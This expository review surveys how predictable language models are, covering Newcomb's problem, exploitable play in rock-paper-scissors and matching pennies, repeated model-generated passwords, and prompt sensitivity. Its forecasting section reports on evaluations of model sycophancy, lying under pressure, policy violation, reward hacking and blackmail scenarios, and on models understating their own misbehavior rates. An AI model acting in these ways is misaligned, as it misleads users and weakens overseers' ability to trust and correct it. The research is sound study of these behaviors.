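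The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. At temperature 0, changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on a standard map of cultural values, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Some of these versions arguably ask a slightly different question, since a world citizen might reasonably hold different views from an average person. Whether the change in answers is inconsistent or reasonable, a predictor has to know which version the model will be given. The same problem is more severe for a situation that nobody has sampled.

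### How much accuracy is enough?

The accuracy a predictor needs depends on the stakes. In a game that Kovařík and colleagues analyze, Alice decides whether to lend money to Bob, whose robot acts for him. She gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. If the robot cooperates 80% of the time, "cooperate" is the best prediction, but Alice loses $4,000 on average if she relies on it and lends. She breaks even only if the robot cooperates five times in six. Experiments are needed to find out whether opponents can profit from the habits of actual language models.

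At the other extreme, accuracy barely above chance can matter a lot. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a person facing a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the person would take both.

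| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whichever choice the person makes. Treating the choice as evidence about the prediction gives these expected values:

One box: 1,000,000q

Both boxes: 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

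Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000q is greater than 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy q must be above 0.5005. This is hardly better than a coin flip, but it is enough because the million is so much larger than the thousand. At 60% accuracy, the expected values are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the threshold for any pair of prizes as (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. If the transparent box held $700,000, the threshold would be 85%. An accuracy of 90% would then favor taking one box and an accuracy of 82% would favor taking both, so the choice could depend on whether the predictor guesses the mode or runs one copy.

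Lewis defines a predictor's accuracy as the average of its accuracy when the person takes one box and its accuracy when the person takes both. This definition matters for low-variance choosers. Suppose a chooser takes one box 90% of the time, at random, and knows this. A predictor that always guesses "one box" is right 90% of the time overall. But it is right whenever the chooser takes one box and never when the chooser takes both, so its accuracy in Lewis's sense is 50%, just below the threshold. Because this predictor always guesses "one box", the million is there whatever the chooser does, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. A predictor that runs a copy of the chooser is right in 90% of the cases where the chooser takes one box and 10% of the cases where the chooser takes both, which also averages 50%.

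The result changes if the chooser doesn't know their own tendency. Suppose they think it equally likely that they take one box 90% of the time or both boxes 90% of the time, and the predictor knows which. Their choice is then evidence of their tendency, and a predictor who guesses the more frequent choice is right 90% of the time, whichever choice they make. A high modal share therefore makes a choice predictable, but it creates a Newcomb problem only if the choice also gives the chooser evidence of what the predictor expected. Lewis notes that the conflict disappears when people are apt to choose at random. Nozick excludes such cases by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty if it expects the person to randomize.

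Causal decision theorists such as Lewis reject the calculation that produces the threshold. The million is either in the box or not, and nothing the person does now can change that. Either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. They hold that this is true whether the predictor is 50.05% accurate, 99% accurate or certain to be right, because greater accuracy makes the choice better evidence of what is in the box but does not let it affect the contents.

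Nozick defends the distinction with an example in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 magazine column. A man may have inherited a gene that causes both a fatal disease and a leaning toward scholarship. He would prefer to be an academic, but becoming one would be evidence that he has the gene, so he decides to play baseball instead. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's career can't change who his father was. He also warns that resembling a clear case isn't enough to settle a difficult one. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine about Newcomb's problem, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both.

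People who take one box tend to end up richer, but causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. As the encyclopedia explains, many of them can still accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor examines you. The predictor responds to that disposition, so forming it early enough helps to put the million in the box.

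## Can an opponent profit from a model's repeated choices?

Being easy to predict can make a person richer in Newcomb's problem, but it is a disadvantage in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who anticipates a move can play the one that beats it. Several experiments have measured how much an opponent could gain by predicting a language model's moves.

### Mixed strategies

A player who always plays rock has a pure strategy, and an opponent who notices can win every round with paper. A player with a mixed strategy chooses at random, with a set probability for each move. Suppose a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper then wins 50% of the rounds, ties 25% and loses 25% on average, for a net gain of 25 rounds in every 100. If the player instead picks each move with probability one third, no opposing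 strategy can do better than break even on average. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

To avoid being exploited, a player has to choose each move with the right frequency and independently of everything the opponent can see, such as the earlier moves. Someone who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order plays each a third of the time, but loses every round once an opponent spots the cycle.

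### An opponent who sees the probabilities

West and Potts tested the Llama 3.1 models from their random-integer experiment in two games against a program. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds, and the prompt listed the previous rounds of the game. In each round of hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched one.

Before each round, the program read the model's next-token probabilities to find the move the model was most likely to make. It then played the counter to that move or, in the hiding game, searched that hiding place. In both games, the model loses a round exactly when the program predicts its move correctly, so the loss rate is also the program's accuracy. The net score is the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. The table shows the results for the models with 70 billion parameters.

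| Model | Rock-paper-scissors: predicted correctly | Net score | Hide-and-seek: predicted correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 33.3% | 0.0 | 14.3% | 71.4 |
| Base | 49.4% | −15.0 | 24.5% | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | 47.7% | −21.3 | 46.9% | 6.2 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | 55.2% | −34.0 | 65.1% | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 55.9% | −33.6 | 66.8% | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | 67.1% | −50.1 | 69.0% | −38.0 |

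The base model's choices were far from random, but the program predicted Llama-Instruct's much more often. In hide-and-seek, it found the base model in about a quarter of the rounds and Llama-Instruct in more than two thirds.

Tulu's developers made the DPO version by training the SFT version further, so comparing the two also shows what preference tuning adds. DPO lowered the net score in both games and at both model sizes. In rock-paper-scissors, it lowered the score by 12.7 points at 70 billion parameters and 9.5 at 8 billion, at least twice the reduction from SFT. In hide-and-seek, it lowered the score by 36.4 and 31.8 points, compared with 44.8 and 52.0 for SFT. This is stronger evidence against DPO than the results from the one-word prompts, where DPO hardly changed the variety of the small Tulu model's answers. The final stage of reinforcement learning changed the scores by about five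 points at most.

SFT did not always make the model easier to predict. In rock-paper-scissors at 70 billion parameters, the program predicted the SFT model slightly less often than the base model. The SFT model's net score was lower only because it won fewer, and tied more, of the rounds the program predicted wrongly.

To see where the losses came from, West and Potts looked at the probability of the model's most likely move in each round of rock-paper-scissors, which limits how accurately an opponent can predict that round. For the base models, this probability was usually near 50% and never became very high. The large Llama-Instruct model was almost completely deterministic in some rounds. All the tuned models were also more deterministic after a win or a tie than after a loss, so an opponent would predict them best in the rounds just after failing to beat them. The base models showed no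 consistent pattern.

A real opponent would not see these probabilities. Someone with access to the same model could estimate them by replaying the game so far and sampling many next moves. But each history of moves needs its own samples, and two rounds of rock-paper-scissors already have 81 possible histories. The scores therefore measure how exploitable the models are in principle, and a human player would probably win less. West and Potts suggest that the weakness may be good for safety, because unpredictable strategies are mostly useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

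### Current models in matching pennies

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models using only their answers. Three were open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Foster is concerned that people now delegate strategic decisions to AI agents, including some where being predictable is a disadvantage, such as when to hold a sale or whom to audit.

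The game is a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, wants the two choices to match, and the other, Column, wants them to differ. The table gives the prizes in one version.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $400, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

In equilibrium, each player's mix has to make the other player indifferent between their two actions. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column is indifferent when

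100p + 200(1 − p) = 200p + 100(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row is indifferent when

400q + 100(1 − q) = 100q + 200(1 − q)

which gives q = 1/4. Foster also used versions in which the $400 prize was $200 or $800. Row should still play Top half the time in both, because Column's prizes haven't changed. Column should play Left half the time in the $200 version and one time in eight in the $800 version. A larger prize for Row should therefore change only what Column does.

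Foster asked for each decision in a fresh conversation. Every prompt came in 12 versions, which used different letters for the two actions and listed them in different orders. The open models answered each version 40 times and the commercial ones 10 times. Foster also multiplied or divided all the hypothetical prizes by 10. This made little difference, so the results below pool the three scales.

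When the models reasoned before answering, all six responded to their own prize. As Row in the $800 version, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. People make the same mistake. In a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of subjects played Top in a game with payoffs in the same proportions. An opponent who expects Top can play Right and earn $200, a third more than the $150 that Column earns on average in equilibrium.

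In the $200 version, Gemma 4 as Row chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies, and the other five models chose the first-listed action at least 96% of the time. Because Foster had listed Top first in half of the versions, the models seemed to play the equilibrium perfectly, with Gemma 4 choosing Top in exactly 50% of its replies. An opponent who knows the order of the options can predict every choice Gemma 4 makes, but one who knows only the pooled figure can do no better than a coin flip.

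### How much an opponent could gain

Foster estimated an opponent's profit by randomly splitting the replies to each prompt into two halves, using one to choose the opponent's best action and the other to calculate what that action would have earned. Depending on the model, the opponent would have earned 16% to 56% more than in equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all the prizes.

An opponent's profit depends on which action a model repeats and how often. As Column, Gemini played Right every time in the $400 and $800 versions. In the $800 version, an opponent who anticipates this earns $200 instead of the equilibrium average of $187.50. That is only 7% more, because in equilibrium Column plays Right seven times in eight. Nemotron as Column usually played the action listed first. When that action was Left, an opponent who played Top in the $800 version would have earned over $700 on average.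 This explains why Gemini cost its owner the least of the six models and Nemotron the most, although both were very predictable.

The opponent in these calculations had seen 20 replies to the exact prompt from an open model, or five from a commercial one. Foster did not test other numbers, but a separate measurement of how often two replies to the same prompt match shows how well a single reply predicts another. For five of the models playing as Row, at least 90% of pairs matched at every prize, so one observation would have been nearly as good as 20. For Gemini, only 57% of pairs matched in the $400 version. The models were often less consistent as Column, where GPT-6 Luna's replies matched in between 57% and 68% of pairs. More observations would help an opponent there, as Foster argues they would in general, although the possible profit is also smaller when the model's choices vary.

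These are calculations from recorded replies, with no opponent learning during the game. Foster leaves open whether real opponents would discover these habits and whether the habits persist in actual use. Foster also didn't test any base models, so the experiment shows that current assistants are exploitable but not which part of their training made them so.

### Working out the mix and then choosing one action

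The models' written reasoning shows that they often find the right strategy but don't carry it out. Foster read 68 replies from the $400 and $800 versions. Qwen and Gemma calculated the equilibrium mix correctly in all of their replies (12 and 16, respectively), then gave a reason for choosing one action. Haiku, always in the role of Column, got the mix right in 17 of its 20 replies. It chose Right in half of the 20 because Right had the larger share in the mix, and Left in the rest because the two players would earn more in total. In one reply, Gemma noted that it would flip a coin in equilibrium, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

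This reasoning has some merit. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, both actions earn the same on average, so neither choice is a mistake. Mixing helps only if the opponent could otherwise predict the player's choice, and the prompt described a one-time game against a stranger. But many copies of the model may face the same prompt, and someone who has seen a few of their choices can predict the next one.

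Reasoning usually made the choices more uniform. When Qwen played Row in the $400 version, two of its replies agreed 60% of the time when it answered immediately and 99% of the time when it reasoned first. Nemotron's agreement rose from 55% to 95%. But when Gemma played Column in the same version, its agreement fell from 83% to 73%.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same gap between calculation and choice. They asked five models to assign a fragment of genetic sequence that matched two genes equally well, when 1,000 other fragments had matched gene A and 1,500 had matched gene B. To keep the totals accurate, a model should answer A 40% of the time. The models worked this out and then almost never answered A. In a version of matching pennies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also nearly always chose the action with the larger share in the equilibrium mix. The choices of Claude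 Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 changed irregularly as the prizes changed, and matched neither the equilibrium nor this rule.

### Following a stated probability

A model that fails in a game may have chosen the wrong probabilities for its moves or failed to follow the right ones. Both papers therefore also tested whether models could follow probabilities they were given. Yang and Zhang asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum of 2 had almost no effect.

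The stated probability also overrode strong habits. Given a fair coin and "sun" listed before "moon", Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always answered "sun". When the stated probability of "sun" was 49%, it never did. A predictor who has read such an instruction can therefore be right almost every time, but would be right at most 51% of the time if the model followed the instruction.

Foster's newer models did the same. When the models used reasoning and the probabilities were unequal, Qwen and Gemma each chose the likelier action in all 3,840 replies, Haiku and Gemini chose it in all 960 of theirs, and Luna chose it in all but six. The less likely action almost never appeared, even when its probability was a third.

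Yang and Zhang suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer, but they did not compare training stages. Jang and colleagues did, and found that most of OLMo 2's increase in error came before that kind of reinforcement learning began. They also varied the amount of tuning continuously by taking the difference between the weights of the OLMo 2 base model and its SFT version and adding different amounts of it to the base model. Adding 125% of the difference raised the average distance from the requested probabilities to 0.41, from 0.32 for the SFT version.

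Additional training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which received much more training on text other than instructions, followed stated probabilities about as well as its base model, with an average distance of 0.17 compared with 0.20. The instruction-tuned version had a distance of 0.54. Training a model to follow instructions therefore seems to cause much of the failure, though these results don't isolate the contribution of preference tuning.

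### Patterns across several choices

When a model can see its earlier choices, it often gets the overall frequencies right but in a predictable pattern. Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, each with a 49% chance of being "1". The first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1", which brought the overall share of "1" close to half.

Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row under the same stated probabilities, with a list of its previous choices in the prompt. With equal probabilities, five of the six models kept their totals close to 50–50 by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each action, a split that independent coin flips would produce only about a quarter of the time. With probabilities of one third and two thirds, 44 of Gemma's 48 sequences contained the less likely action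 exactly three times. An opponent who has counted the first nine choices in such a sequence can usually predict the tenth.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, observed this when copies of four older instruction-tuned models played ordinary matching pennies against each other for 50 rounds, with a prompt that stated the 50–50 equilibrium. When the models answered without reasoning, the three larger ones came very close to 50–50, but they did so by alternating between heads and tails. In some games without random sampling, one player won every round even though both players chose each side exactly half the time. The losing player could see the history but never adapted. A predictable player loses money only to an opponent who uses the pattern, and these models were poor at noticing that they were losing to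 such an opponent.

### Giving the model a random number generator

If models can work out a mix but not carry it out, a source of random numbers should help. Foster repeated both tasks with a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The models could decide whether and how to use it. To play Top with probability one half, for instance, a model could choose Top whenever the number was below 0.5.

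With stated probabilities, the tool nearly solved the problem. All six models used it in almost every decision, and the average gap between requested and actual frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. Chance variation alone would produce a gap of 1 to 3 points.

In the game, the models had to decide for themselves that they needed to randomize. The table shows how often they used the tool in the $400 and $800 versions, and the opponent's estimated gain over the equilibrium payoff across all versions.

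| Model | Gain without the tool | Decisions that used the tool | Gain with the tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 94% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | 99% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 85% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 62% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 62% | 6.6% |

The opponent still gained between about 4% and 14% against Nemotron, Gemma, Gemini and Qwen. The gains against Haiku and Luna could be zero. But the estimate for Luna is almost the same as Qwen's, and Foster had only a quarter as many replies from Luna, so the data don't show that Luna is harder to exploit. More observations would not have helped the opponent much against Gemma. Foster estimates that even an opponent who knew Gemma's exact probabilities would gain at most about 16%.

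Gemma and Nemotron remained exploitable for different reasons. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions in the $200 version, where nothing favored either action, but hardly ever when one prize was larger. Nemotron used it almost every time but with the wrong mix. As Column in the $800 version, it played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%, so an opponent who always played Top would earn about $314 on average instead of $187.50. This mistake accounts for most of Nemotron's 13.7%.

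*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also separates the decision to randomize from the ability to do so, by letting the system make the random choice for the model. In its game, modeled on a Chinese story about a horse race, the equilibrium is to choose completely at random. Stronger models randomized more often when the prompt told them this was the equilibrium, but not consistently. When the right mix is known, Foster advises giving the model both the probabilities and the tool.

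### Guessing a model's passwords

Someone choosing a password also faces an opponent who tries to guess it. For *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the security company Irregular gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations, at a temperature of 0.7. The 50 passwords included only 30 distinct ones, and one 16-character password appeared 18 times. Someone who guessed that password would have been right 36% of the time. If the characters had been random, the chance of guessing correctly would have been less than one in 10²⁹.

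Temperature explains only part of this. At temperature 0, Claude gave its most common password all ten times. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, it still gave that password twice in ten attempts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash repeated whole passwords less often, but their passwords also followed clear patterns. For example, nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the letter v. None of Claude's 50 passwords repeated a character. Tuned models similarly avoid repeats when asked for a list of random numbers.

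Irregular estimates that Claude's passwords have about 27 bits of entropy, compared with 98 for random ones. The estimate adds up the entropy at each position as if the characters were independent. But a password that begins like the most common one is likely to continue like it, so the true entropy must be lower. For an attacker's first guess, the relevant measure is min-entropy, which is only about 1.5 bits here.

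An attacker trying to guess a password generated by a model would need much less access than the program in West and Potts's games had. They could ask the same model for passwords and try the most common ones first, though they would have to guess which model and roughly which prompt the victim had used. Irregular attributes the repetition to how language models work in general, since they learn to predict likely text, but it tested only finished assistants. Finding out how much of the repetition comes from tuning would require a comparison with base models.

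As in Foster's game, a model may not use a source of randomness even when one is available. Coding agents can run a standard command that generates a secure password. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually did so when asked to "generate" a password, but when asked to "suggest" one, it wrote the password itself. Agents also create passwords while setting up databases and other services, often without the developer noticing. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for character sequences typical of Claude's and Gemini's passwords and found dozens of matches.

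## Can outsiders anticipate a model in situations they have not sampled?

An attacker can guess a model's passwords by first asking the same model for passwords, but other people often have to predict how a model will respond to prompts that nobody has tried. A company that deploys an AI agent cannot list every request the agent will receive, and a safety tester cannot stage every situation in which a model might misbehave. Agreement between repeated answers to one prompt helps them only if something about those answers carries over to other prompts.

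### Repeating an answer and forecasting one

A standard identity from information theory separates the two tasks. Let X be the situation a model faces, drawn at random from all those it might meet, and let A be its answer. Then

H(A) = H(A|X) + I(A;X)

H(A) is the entropy of the answers pooled over all situations. H(A|X) is the average entropy of repeated samples within one situation, which is what most studies of repetitive models measure. The mutual information I(A;X) is the part of H(A) that comes from differences between situations.

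Suppose a model approves half of all loan applications. If it decides each one at random, H(A|X) is one bit and I(A;X) is zero. If it always makes the same decision about the same application, H(A|X) is zero and I(A;X) is one bit. A forecaster who knows only the approval rate will be right half the time in either case. Nobody can do better with the random model, but someone who works out how the consistent model treats different applications could be right every time. Lower variance in repeated answers therefore raises the maximum possible accuracy, but how close a forecaster gets to it depends on how well they understand how answers change between situations.

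### Forecasting how often a model misbehaves

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 15 ways of making such forecasts. Its nine evaluations included exam questions, sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking an operator's policy. The study tested 12 model configurations from six labs. Six were small and medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning.

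Each evaluation has a set of conditions, and the researchers measured a rate for each. In the sycophancy test, for example, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. A forecasting method predicts the rate in every condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in pattern, and 0 means no relationship. The table gives average correlations for nine of the methods.

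| Information used | Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
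| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| New samples from similar scenarios | The model's measured behavior | 0.14 |
| Other models' rates in the same conditions | Their average | 0.53 |

The best forecasts came from averaging other models' measured behavior, without querying the target model. Their correlation of 0.53 corresponds to about 28% of the variation in rates, compared with about 8% for the analyst's 0.28. However, averaging can predict an unsampled model only in situations where someone has already run the other models. For a situation in which nobody has run any model, the highest score in the table is 0.35.

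Averaging other models' scores works as a prediction method where models share a tendency. Exam subjects that are hard for one model are usually hard for the others, so the other models' average predicted a model's scores on the capability test with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behavior that is specific to it as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. This share was about 0.04 for capability and 0.10 for reward hacking.

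On an agentic test of whether models violate a policy while carrying out tasks, the share was about 0.97. The other models' average had a correlation of −0.09 with the target's rates, so it did not help predict which scenarios would lead the target to break the policy. Methods that consulted the target also did poorly, and none of the 15 methods scored above 0.24. This may be partly because these methods had only the start of what could become a long interaction.

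Sampling the model in similar situations also helped little. The researchers generated new scenarios from the description of each condition and measured the target model's behavior in them. This gave a correlation of only 0.14, or 0.11 when the generator had also seen the real questions. The exception was a test of agentic misalignment, with scenarios such as blackmail, where the correlation was 0.56. Someone who samples a model thoroughly in one situation may therefore learn little about how it behaves in a nearly identical one.

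These scores are about rates, and a forecaster who knows a model's rate may still be unable to predict any single choice. If a model gives in to pushback on history questions 40% of the time, it may give in on the same 40% of questions every time, or on each question 40% of the time. Asking each question repeatedly would show which is true.

Correlation also can't measure success at predicting behavior that never changes. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where frontier models behaved almost identically across all the agentic conditions, because there was no pattern to predict. But a model that never breaks the policy is the easiest to predict. The averages therefore measure how well outsiders anticipate differences between situations, and omit some of the cases where low variance would help prediction most.

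### Asking the model itself

The table gives little evidence that a model is the best source on its own behavior. Questions about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well as questions about the model itself, and produced less flattering answers. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than that of a generic agent. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

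Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had earlier found that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, at least on simple questions. They showed a model a prompt and asked about one property of the answer it would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The model had to reply without written reasoning. They then ran the prompt in a separate conversation at temperature 0 and checked the prediction against the answer.

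The baseline was to guess the most common answer for each type of question, ignoring the particular prompt. Before training, models predicted their own behavior about as well as this baseline. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behavior raised its average accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. It then beat the baseline for some properties of its answers but not for others, such as the third word.

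The researchers also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 3.1 70B, using as many examples of Llama's behavior as Llama itself had learned from. Llama's predictions of itself were still 17 percentage points more accurate, even though GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. But models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not make them better at related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

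At temperature 0, repeated samples hardly vary, so anyone who could run the prompt once could predict later answers correctly nearly every time. GPT-4o had to predict the second character of its own answers without running the prompt first, and it was wrong about half the time even after training for the task. The second character is unusually hard to predict, and choices between a few options should be easier. Still, the experiment shows that answers can be both almost perfectly repeatable and hard to predict.

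Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that one model may predict another badly simply because the two differ, so a fair test has to compare a model with a near-copy. They used 21 open models, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting point. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English and compared its answer with the probabilities it gave the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model. Answers and probabilities also agreed only weakly overall, so a model's stated preferences can be a poor guide to what it tends to write.

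These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about trained ones. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, accept that finding but propose a stricter standard, under which a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their test, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. After a request for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the temperature was. They were no more accurate than chance, or than other models guessing about them. Asking a model how random its answers are therefore can't replace sampling them.

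Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that the trained models had access to information that outsiders lacked, but point out that a model could get this information by simulating its own answer, without representing its internal states. The difference matters for theories of introspection but much less for prediction. If the information comes from simulating the answer, an outsider can get it by running the model on the prompt.

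### Rewording the question

If a model's answers stay the same under small changes to the prompt, samples from one wording are a fair guide to its answers under others. In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, tuned models switched between right and wrong answers more often when the prompt was paraphrased than when the same prompt was resampled. The few studies that compare base and tuned models have conflicting results on whether tuning makes answers less sensitive to wording.

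In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, with 15 natural wordings for each. The tuned models were generally more stable across wordings, but some instability remained at every level of difficulty. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer at all, since the base models often produced text that was not an answer. The study includes few clean tests of preference tuning. Of its nine exact pairs of base and tuned models, only the three Llama 2 pairs involve RLHF, while the tuned models in the other six were tuned only on example answers to many tasks.

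Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that base models were more consistent than tuned ones. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model was about 60% more consistent across related questions than its tuned version, and base models were also more consistent across paraphrases. The tuned models, like the human participants, were consistent on some topics but not on others.

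The choice of measure may explain the disagreement. Moore and colleagues compare the probabilities a model gives to all the options, using a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The invented figures below show how this measure can differ from what a forecaster cares about.

| Model | "Yes" under wording 1 | "Yes" under wording 2 | Divergence in bits |
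|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 55% | 45% | 0.007 |
| Confident | 99% | 80% | 0.083 |

The undecided model is over ten times more consistent by this measure. But someone who sampled answers to the first wording and guessed "yes" for the second would be right 45% of the time with the undecided model and 80% with the confident one. Base models that spread their probability more evenly could therefore score as consistent but be harder to predict.

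Evidence on SFT alone is also mixed. In the experiment by Samanta and colleagues, SFT made a model's random choices nearly independent of the phrase that opened its reply. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge search results with one fixed instruction, then tested them with paraphrases of it. The spread of their scores across paraphrases fell by 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was already much steadier and showed no clear change. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right under two wordings may still get a different 20 wrong each time.

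Broader instruction training seems to help less. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained five base models on three general datasets and found that the conventional method often left them sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Giving the example answers less weight in training made the models more robust. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier work as showing that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity. None of these studies isolates preference tuning, which would require giving the same paraphrases to a model before and after that stage. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of 15 models, includes five base models but draws its main conclusions from the tuned ones.

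Fully trained assistants can still be sensitive to small changes in an instruction. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measures how often a model succeeds on all ten close variants of an instruction. For instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of 96% and succeeded on all ten variants 88% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83% and 40%. If Qwen had an independent 83% chance of success on each variant, it would have passed all ten only 16% of the time. Its failures therefore cluster on certain instructions, and success on one variant is some evidence of success on another.

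A forecaster can at least narrow down the possibilities, because a model that changes its answer when a question is reworded usually moves between two options. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with four options, each worded in six ways. Most models changed some of their answers, but fewer than 6% of the questions in any of the six datasets received three or more different answers.

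The order of the options can affect a model's answer as much as the wording. Foster's models almost always chose the first-listed action when the prizes gave no reason to prefer either one. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Laya, a model designed to choose among options, changed its answer to 25.8% of questions when only the order changed. Further training with shuffled options reduced that share to 7.2%.

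### Adding context

Users also tell a model about themselves, their aims or the views they want it to adopt. If preference tuning makes the model less responsive to such context, its usual answer better predicts its answers in new conversations.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this by training models toward one side of a disagreement over values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each side. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 with SFT, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then asked the models new questions, either without guidance or with an instruction to answer from one side's point of view.

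When not told which side to take, the models increasingly chose the one that training had favored. With SFT, they chose it on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the training data. This extended to topics absent from the training data, such as work and family. The models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. When they failed on a multiple-choice question, they gave the favored answer whichever side the prompt requested. DPO and RLHF also had both effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer.

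Most of the failures occurred because the models had largely lost the ability to identify which option matched the requested view, not because they refused. When the researchers trained the final Llama models to recognize the matching options, their ability to take either side when asked rose from near zero to over 90%, while their usual preference mostly remained. Written answers lost flexibility more slowly than multiple-choice ones. Some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for that side in their own words.

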